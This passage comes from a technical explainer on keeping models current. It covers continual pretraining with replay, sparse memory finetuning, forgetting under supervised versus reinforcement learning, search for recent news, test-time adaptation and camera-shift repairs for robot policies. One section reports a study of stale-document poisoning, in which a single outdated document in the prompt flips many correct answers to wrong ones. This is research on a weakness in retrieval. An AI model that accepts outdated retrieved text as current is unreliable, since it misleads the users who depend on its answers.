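So no single share of old data can suit every subject. A developer could in principle replay old pages about mathematics and skip old programming questions. Li and colleagues suggest adapting the share or filtering the old data, but they didn't test a share that varies by subject.

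### How nearly updating matches retraining

These results suggest that pretrained models can be updated without a new architecture if training raises the learning rate and replays old data. Continuing on new data alone, at the low learning rate left by a finished cosine schedule, adapts poorly when the shift is large, and raising the rate without replay causes heavy forgetting. With both changes, average loss comes close to that of retraining. The results cover models with up to 10 billion weights and sequences of up to 113 updates, but not a model that large updated that many times.

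The 2.6-fold saving also depends on how many models the developer needs, because it compares one continually updated model with seven retrained ones. The last retrained model used only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model. When the half-and-half model with falling peaks was limited to 220 billion tokens in total, it did worse than the retrained series on older, current and future text. A developer who needs only one good model should still retrain, but one who needs a current model every month has a strong reason to update continually instead.

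The retrained model also did slightly better on 22 standard tests that don't depend on the date, averaging 50.6% against 50.1% for the best updated model. This gap may be a lasting effect of starting with so much text from a single month, rather than a result of forgetting. When Li and colleagues took the model trained on May 2013 and trained it on all the other months mixed together, it scored 49.9%.

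Nearly all the evidence on specialised subjects comes from perplexity measurements. The models were too small to give clear results on questions about dated facts. The models also kept the same tokeniser for eleven years, although a newer one might split new words into more useful pieces. Retraining could be worth the cost even if updating worked perfectly, because it lets a developer change both the tokeniser and the architecture.

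### Predicting next year's weights

Updating still leaves a model behind as soon as the next month begins. In the monthly experiments, every method did much worse on future text than on current text. One proposed remedy is to look at how the weights changed in past updates and extend the trend:

predicted weights = current weights + α × (current weights − previous weights)

If a weight was 1.0 last month and is 1.2 now, α = 1 gives a prediction of 1.4 for next month. The method fails if the best value then is 1.1, since that would require an α of −0.5.

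Madaan and colleagues found this kind of reversal in practice. Even when they chose α using data from the future months, which developers would not have, the best value fluctuated and was often below 1 or negative. Nylund and colleagues had earlier reported successful extrapolation, but they also tuned their settings on future data.

Comparing weights makes sense only if each month's training starts from the previous month's model. Two networks trained separately can compute the same function with differently arranged weights, so the difference between their weights doesn't represent a change in the data. Starting from the previous month's model kept successive models close together and improved all the methods, but not enough to make extrapolation work.

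Slightly shrinking all the weights reduced perplexity on news text but didn't reliably help on the other datasets Madaan and colleagues tested. They suggest that shrinking the weights makes the model less confident about an uncertain future. Their models had 70 to 770 million weights, so larger models might behave differently. There is little reason to expect much improvement, though, because past weights contain no information about an event that nobody has written about yet.

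### Changing only a few weights

Replay requires the old data, which the developers of open models often don't publish. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) also objects that the amount of data to replay keeps growing, and that a modern model has several stages of training to preserve. It proposes changing only the weights that matter to the new fact and to little else.

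Their model has 1.3 billion weights and a memory layer in place of one ordinary layer. The memory has a million slots, and each token reads only a small number of them. For every batch, the method scores each slot with a formula from document search:

score = share of this batch's reads × log[(B + 1) / (b + 1)]

B is the number of background batches, taken from ordinary pretraining text, and b is the number of those that read the slot. With 1,000 background batches, if all of them read a slot, the logarithm is 0, so the slot's score is 0 however often the new fact uses it. If nine of them read it, the logarithm is about 4.6. The method then trains only the highest-scoring slots. In terms of the linear example, it aims for updates that barely overlap with old inputs.

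Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, training 500 slots at each step. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 11%, compared with 89% after fine-tuning all the weights and 71% with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two.

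This was a severe test for ordinary fine-tuning, because each batch contained only paraphrases of a single fact and none of the methods used replay. Forgetting was milder when the models learned from varied Wikipedia passages, though the sparse method still did best. The results don't show that the sparse method would beat a recipe with 5% replay, or that it can learn from a year of web text. It is better suited to small corrections, such as a new minister's name.

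Most existing models have no memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and reports that the models then learn new facts quickly with minimal forgetting. In the same tests, models updated with full fine-tuning learned little, and their mathematical reasoning was badly damaged.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Forgetting also occurs when developers fine-tune a model for a new skill. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers written by someone else, while reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model trains on its own answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning across several models and tasks. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that a group of models lost almost none of their ability to follow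 instructions during reinforcement learning.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains this by how far training moves a model's answers on the new task from its original ones. The distance is measured by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the original and trained models give the same answer. The experiments covered both language and robot models.

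Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual wording 30% of the time, correctly in an unusual wording 1% of the time, and wrongly the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning can eliminate the wrong answers by raising the probabilities of both correct answers in proportion, to about 97% and 3%. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln(1/0.31), or about 1.2. Training the model to copy demonstrations that all use the unusual wording moves it much further, to ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6.

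In later results, models that moved further during training did not always forget more. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability despite a larger KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used another measure of distance in some small runs, where two models moved almost equally far but retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance.

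How much a model forgets also depends on the demonstrations it learns from. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Gemma model forgot more than a Qwen model when both were trained to copy answers from a larger Qwen model, presumably because the larger model's style was closer to the smaller Qwen's own. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes much of the forgetting to words in the demonstrations that contradict the model's confident predictions. Leaving those words out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

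Neither approach is an obvious way to replace outdated facts. A new minister's name contradicts a confident prediction, so leaving out such words would leave the new fact unlearned. Reinforcement learning can reward the name only if the model sometimes produces it, which is unlikely if the name never appeared in training.

The advantage of on-policy training may also come partly from poorly chosen settings for supervised fine-tuning. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated earlier comparisons using lower learning rates and smaller batches. On a software tool-use task, a 7-billion-weight model scored only 1 percentage point lower on the new skill and retained 9 points more of its earlier abilities. In another comparison, supervised fine-tuning with such settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no forgetting.

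Most of their experiments compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model sees the correct answer and guides the original. They chose the settings for each method by adding the gain on the new task to the change in earlier abilities. The results, in percentage points, were:

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: loss |
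|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Bar examination | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning was competitive with self-distillation on chemistry but not on the bar examination. When Joshi and colleagues allowed at most 3 points of forgetting, supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 points on the law questions, while self-distillation gained 18.5. On-policy training such as self-distillation therefore has an advantage on some tasks, though it is smaller and less general than the earlier comparisons suggested.

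None of the training statistics examined in the study predicted forgetting. Runs that destroyed old abilities had similar loss on the new task to harmless runs, and their weights had moved a similar distance. A developer therefore has to retest the old abilities directly, but three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine categories in the study. Choosing settings by the new task alone would have gained 2.2 points in chemistry but lost another 7.1 points of earlier ability.

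## Adapting after deployment

A developer can avoid the risks of retraining by leaving the weights alone and putting new information in the model's input. If a language model's training ended before May and a prompt states that a new minister took office that month, the model can usually name her for the rest of the conversation. Deployed models can therefore adapt in at least this way.

### How a frozen model uses new information

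Every layer of a language model uses an operation called attention, which scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their scores. If the prompt contains "Novak became minister in May", "Novak" can become the most probable answer to a later question about the minister. Researchers call this use of the prompt in-context learning. It works for words as well as facts. For instance, one example sentence helped models define new Korean slang.

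Adding text to the input also changes the kind of shift. The bare question "Who is the minister?" now has a different right answer than it did in training, which is concept shift. If the input includes a current news article, the right answer is still whichever name the article gives, as in training. Only the input has changed, which is covariate shift, and a model can handle that if it reads unfamiliar articles well. Lazaridou and colleagues found that a year of drift had not damaged this reading ability.

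Retrieval finds the text automatically:

1. The model writes a search query.
2. A program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, usually as titles with short extracts.
3. The model can request the full text of a page or search again.
4. It answers from the enlarged input.

New information affects the model's output only while it remains in the input. An assistant can save notes and insert them into later conversations, but it has to choose the right notes each time.

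### How much search helps with recent events

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested models on 200 questions about news from November and December 2025. GPT-5.1 wrote the questions from groups of related articles so that answering one would typically require several searches, and a person checked the questions. Each model could make up to five searches and read up to five full pages.

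| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% |

Some of the answers that models got right without search were good guesses. For example, several models guessed that the CIA had struck a dock in Venezuela, because the agency has a long history of covert operations.

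Models' results with search differ partly because some operate the tool better than others. Kimi K2 Thinking used the wrong format for a search or page request in 44% of samples, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search system also matters. GPT-5.2 reached 90.0% with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 40.0% with Anthropic's. The researchers couldn't control how many searches those services made, so they could only speculate about the causes.

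These results are good evidence that search can supply facts a model never learned. They don't show how well search replaces facts that have changed, because Zhang and colleagues excluded questions whose answers might change. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) tested eight models on real-time information over six days in January 2026. Scores were much lower, with the best two models averaging 46%. The models often relied on extracts from the search results instead of opening an authoritative page, and DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied by over 11 points within 24 hours. Telling a model to prioritise the current date over dates in the retrieved pages helped with some questions.

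### When a model doesn't search

A model that can search still has to recognise when it should. This is difficult because an outdated answer was once correct, and the model may have learned it very well. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) reports that models struggle to decide when to retrieve evidence if the question doesn't indicate that the answer must be recent. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), when a model that directed other agents had no reasoning step, it often stopped at a plausible guess from memory without checking it.

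*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that models are quite good at judging when their own knowledge is enough. Models gave better responses when they chose not to search than when they searched. However, the unsearched prompts may have been easier, and a high average can include a few confident answers that are out of date. Search generally improved responses to the prompts that needed it, but they were still worse than responses to the other prompts.

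Searching every time isn't a complete solution either. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that noisy or irrelevant results can make a model less likely to decline a question that has no good answer. Search is also sometimes unnecessary because the model has already learned the current fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which four open models gave an outdated answer by default but could produce the newer one. Adding a date to the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases.

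### When the retrieved page is out of date

Search can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with an outdated one. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. They first recorded which questions a model answered correctly by itself, then asked those questions again with one outdated document in the prompt. The poisoning rate is the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

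The rate was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model when the prompt did not tell them to follow the document. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. The higher rates are weaker evidence about the models' judgement, because the models were partly following instructions. The lower rates are more worrying, since an ordinary search could produce the same situation. But each document was little more than a one-line recommendation with a year, and a real search would usually return several pages, some of which might mention the change.

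Outdated documents can mislead even models that answer correctly without them. In a stress test, GPT-5.5 answered 83 medical questions correctly without retrieval, but got 74 of them wrong when given one outdated document. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they could evidently use retrieved text but often failed to identify when it no longer applied.

To isolate that judgement, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and dated the question either before or after the document's guidance was replaced. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. A publication date of 2019 doesn't show whether the advice expired in 2020 or is still valid, so a search system would need to store the period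 of validity too.

Most web pages don't state such a period. Ranking recent documents higher is easier. This reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but it helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could put the outdated document first.

There is less evidence that models ignore a retrieved page in favour of what they learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) finds that four of five models followed a single supplied text 94% to 100% of the time, even for facts they had learned with high certainty. By contrast, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as relying on memory for well-known facts and on the supplied text when they are less confident. *MemoReason* (2026) reports a slight tendency for models to fall back on memory when a document lacks the answer, but the effect was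 not statistically significant.

For current models, choosing between conflicting texts in the input seems harder than accepting what a single text states. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that a model often repeats an outdated fact from one text even when the correction is in the same input.

### Test-time adaptation without labels

A robot under a new lamp can't search the web for the right movement. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a model during use with the unlabelled inputs it receives. A common version, entropy minimisation, trains the model to be more confident about those inputs. If the model gives K classes the probabilities p₁ to p_K, the entropy is

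H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K)

The entropy of a classifier's prediction is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. After each batch, gradient descent changes some of the weights to lower the average entropy. Tent, a widely used method, changes only the scales and offsets in the network's normalisation layers.

Nothing in the formula refers to the right answer. Suppose a classifier has to tell bowls from cups. It computes a score z and gives "bowl" the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With two classes, the derivative of H with respect to p is ln[(1 − p)/p], which equals −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Therefore

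change in H per unit of z = −z × p(1 − p)

If z is positive, raising it lowers the entropy, and if z is negative, lowering it does. Each step makes the model more confident in the answer it already favours. Now suppose the picture shows a cup but the model gives "bowl" a probability of 80%, so z is 1.39. With a step size of 1, applied directly to z for simplicity, the results are:

| | Probability of "bowl" | Entropy | Loss on the right answer |
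|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| After 1 step | 83% | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| After 10 steps | 96% | 0.16 | 3.25 |

The entropy falls as intended, while the answer gets worse.

Entropy minimisation can still help, because inputs share weights and the correct predictions may outweigh the wrong ones. Suppose bowls normally score 2 and cups −2, and a new lamp adds 1 to every score. The method can adjust one offset shared by all the scores. A bowl now scores 3 and pushes the offset up by 0.14, while a cup scores −1 and pushes it down by 0.20. If bowls and cups are equally common, the offset falls and starts to cancel the lamp's effect.

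If the lamp adds 3 instead, bowls score 5 and cups score 1, so the model classifies both as bowls. Bowls push the offset up by 0.03 and cups push it up by 0.20, so every step increases the model's confidence that cups are bowls. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes two such shortcuts in real networks, inflating all the scores and pushing every input towards one class. It reports that the risk is greater when the original model is less accurate.

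The method is also unsuited to concept shift. If a word's meaning changes, a model can still be completely confident in the old meaning. Its entropy is then already as low as possible, so minimising entropy won't correct the error.

### Collapse over long streams

*Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested adaptation on sequences of 7.5 million ImageNet images with gradually changing distortions, such as snow and blur. The table gives average accuracy at the middle level of difficulty.

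| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.3% |
| Recomputing normalisation statistics | 27.9% |
| Tent | 1.4% |
| EATA | 35.4% |
| EATA with a reset every 1,000 steps | 38.9% |
| EATA with adaptive resets | 42.2% |

Tent did far worse than leaving the model unchanged. Recomputing the normalisation statistics, the average and spread of the network's internal signals in each batch, raised accuracy by over 10 points without gradient descent. EATA trains only on inputs with low entropy, skips inputs similar to earlier ones and penalises large changes to the weights. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) also filters out high-entropy inputs and looks for weights where small changes barely affect the entropy. Filtering reduces noise but doesn't remove wrong answers that the model is confident in.

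Resetting the model to its original weights discards the accumulated errors. In a smaller test with about 900,000 images, Tent's accuracy rose from 15.9% without resets to 39.3% with a reset every 750 steps. The right interval is hard to choose in advance. *RDumb++* (2026) points out that a fixed schedule may discard useful adaptation too early or reset the model only after it has collapsed.

Wang and colleagues instead watch how often predictions on the same images change from one version of the model to the next. This count usually falls at first, and when it rises again by a set amount, the method replaces the weights:

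new weights = 0.2 × current weights + 0.75 × original weights

On the smaller test, this timing gave Tent 39.0%, almost as good as the best fixed interval. It doesn't need a separate dataset to choose the interval, but the developer still has to choose how large a rise triggers a reset.

Resets make adaptation safer partly by preventing the model from accumulating much experience. Accuracy on the hardest sequences was still only 12.9%. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes models as highly prone to collapse during long-term adaptation. These experiments used image classifiers. If the model controlling a robot arm collapsed in the same way, the arm could break something before anyone reset the model.

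### Two repairs for a moved camera

Robot developers can correct for a moved camera more reliably because they know what has changed. One method uses a new demonstration, and the other redraws the camera image.

The first repair is the scale-and-offset correction to π0.5's image features, which Li and colleagues published in December 2025. It needs one demonstration per task from the new angle. A larger version, which makes small updates inside the image encoder using 4.7 million trainable parameters, reached 90.8% success, compared with 87.1% for the simple correction. Fine-tuning the whole policy with 467 million trainable parameters reached 90.3%, so the additional parameters brought no further benefit.

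The method assumes that the correct movements stay the same and that a simple transformation can realign the features, so it cannot teach a policy a new task or a different kind of reach. Under new lighting, the policy already succeeded 96.2% of the time, and adaptation raised this only to 96.8%. The researchers also adapted a real arm to a new camera angle for five tasks, but reported no success rates for those tests.

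*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, March 2026) presents the other repair, which leaves the policy frozen and puts a second network between the cameras and the policy. This network takes images from the current cameras and generates the images the original cameras would have recorded. The method needs no new demonstrations, but the developer must measure the position and lens settings of both the old and new cameras.

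The table compares success rates in simulation.

| Repair | Camera moved | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and offset for each feature | Overview | 48.5% | 87.1% |
| Updates inside the image encoder | Overview | 48.5% | 90.8% |
| AnyCamVLA | Overview | 69.9% | 94.5% |
| AnyCamVLA | Wrist, long tasks only | 28.6% | 88.6% |

The two studies moved the overview camera by different amounts, as their different starting scores suggest, so the table doesn't show which repair is better. The wrist result extends the earlier evidence from LIBERO-Plus, which left the wrist camera in place. Heo and colleagues observed that moving the wrist camera by just 3 cm could halve the success rate.

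The researchers describe their method as "zero-shot" because the policy needs no further training, but they trained the image-drawing network on 491 simulated scenes. Without this training, success on the long tasks with a moved overview camera was 33.2%, worse than the 49.0% with no repair. With it, success was 88.6%. Real images were closer to the network's original training data, so they used it unchanged on a real arm. Over four tasks with ten trials each, the arm did about as well from the new angle as from the original one.

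AnyCamVLA can fail if the new view is far from the old one and there is only one camera, or if something hides a large part of the scene. It also delays each image by about 30 milliseconds, which could matter for fast movements. And it only corrects the viewpoint, so a policy that fails when the bowl moves would still fail.

Leaving the policy frozen also avoids forgetting. When Heo and colleagues instead fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations from many angles, its success from the original angle gradually fell. Fine-tuning on one task also lowered success from new angles on the other nine tasks. Li and colleagues' smallest repair changes the policy's behaviour, but a developer can undo it exactly by resetting the added scales and offsets to zero.

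### Language models that change their own weights

Some researchers want language models to store new information in their weights during use. In SEAL, a method MIT researchers published in 2025, a language model writes training examples from a new document and then trains on them. Reinforcement learning favours examples that help the updated model answer questions about the document. The researchers found that a series of these updates still caused forgetting. Lin and colleagues designed sparse memory fine-tuning to limit such forgetting.

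Knowledge editing changes selected weights directly to replace a single fact. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* notes that edited facts often fail to carry over to questions that require several steps. For example, an edited model might name the new minister correctly but give her predecessor's birthplace when asked where the current minister was born. The paper favours training a cartridge, a compact set of numbers that stands in for a long text. The model attends to these numbers much as it does to ordinary text, so its own weights can stay fixed.

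No major developer appears to sell a general-purpose assistant whose weights change continuously with each user's conversations. Memory features in commercial assistants generally save text and add it to later prompts. Several companies let customers fine-tune a model, but that is a separate training run that produces another fixed version. Cursor, which makes a code editor, comes closer. It announced in 2025 that it was training its autocomplete model on users' reactions to suggestions and releasing new versions several times a day. The weights are still fixed between releases.

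### Labels, forgetting and repeated testing

Autocomplete is an unusually favourable case because users accept or reject thousands of suggestions. Most conversations don't contain such a clear signal. A user who stops asking questions may have received a good answer or given up, and one who corrects the model may be wrong. The same problem affects robots, which is why RECAP uses human judgements of each attempt. Training on the model's own confident answers requires no human judgement, but it can reinforce errors, as the cup example shows.

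Even accurate labels don't prevent forgetting. A single user's conversations cover few subjects, so the developer would have to replay older data in every update. A model shared between users would receive more varied data, but one user's mistakes or deliberate falsehoods could affect everyone else's answers.

The developer also has to test every changed model, because Joshi and colleagues found that training statistics did not show which runs had destroyed old abilities. Suppose a service keeps a personal copy of the weights for each of a million users, and testing one copy takes ten minutes on one GPU. Testing every copy once would take about 167,000 GPU-hours, roughly a seventh of the computing time for Olmo 3's pretraining. If the service updated every copy daily, it would need that much GPU time for testing each day.

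Updating one shared model in batches takes far less work, because the developer can test each version once and return to the previous one if it fails. For a robot, some of those tests must run on real hardware, where a mistake can damage objects or hurt someone. Users have to wait for the next version, and until then the model can use new information only through its input.
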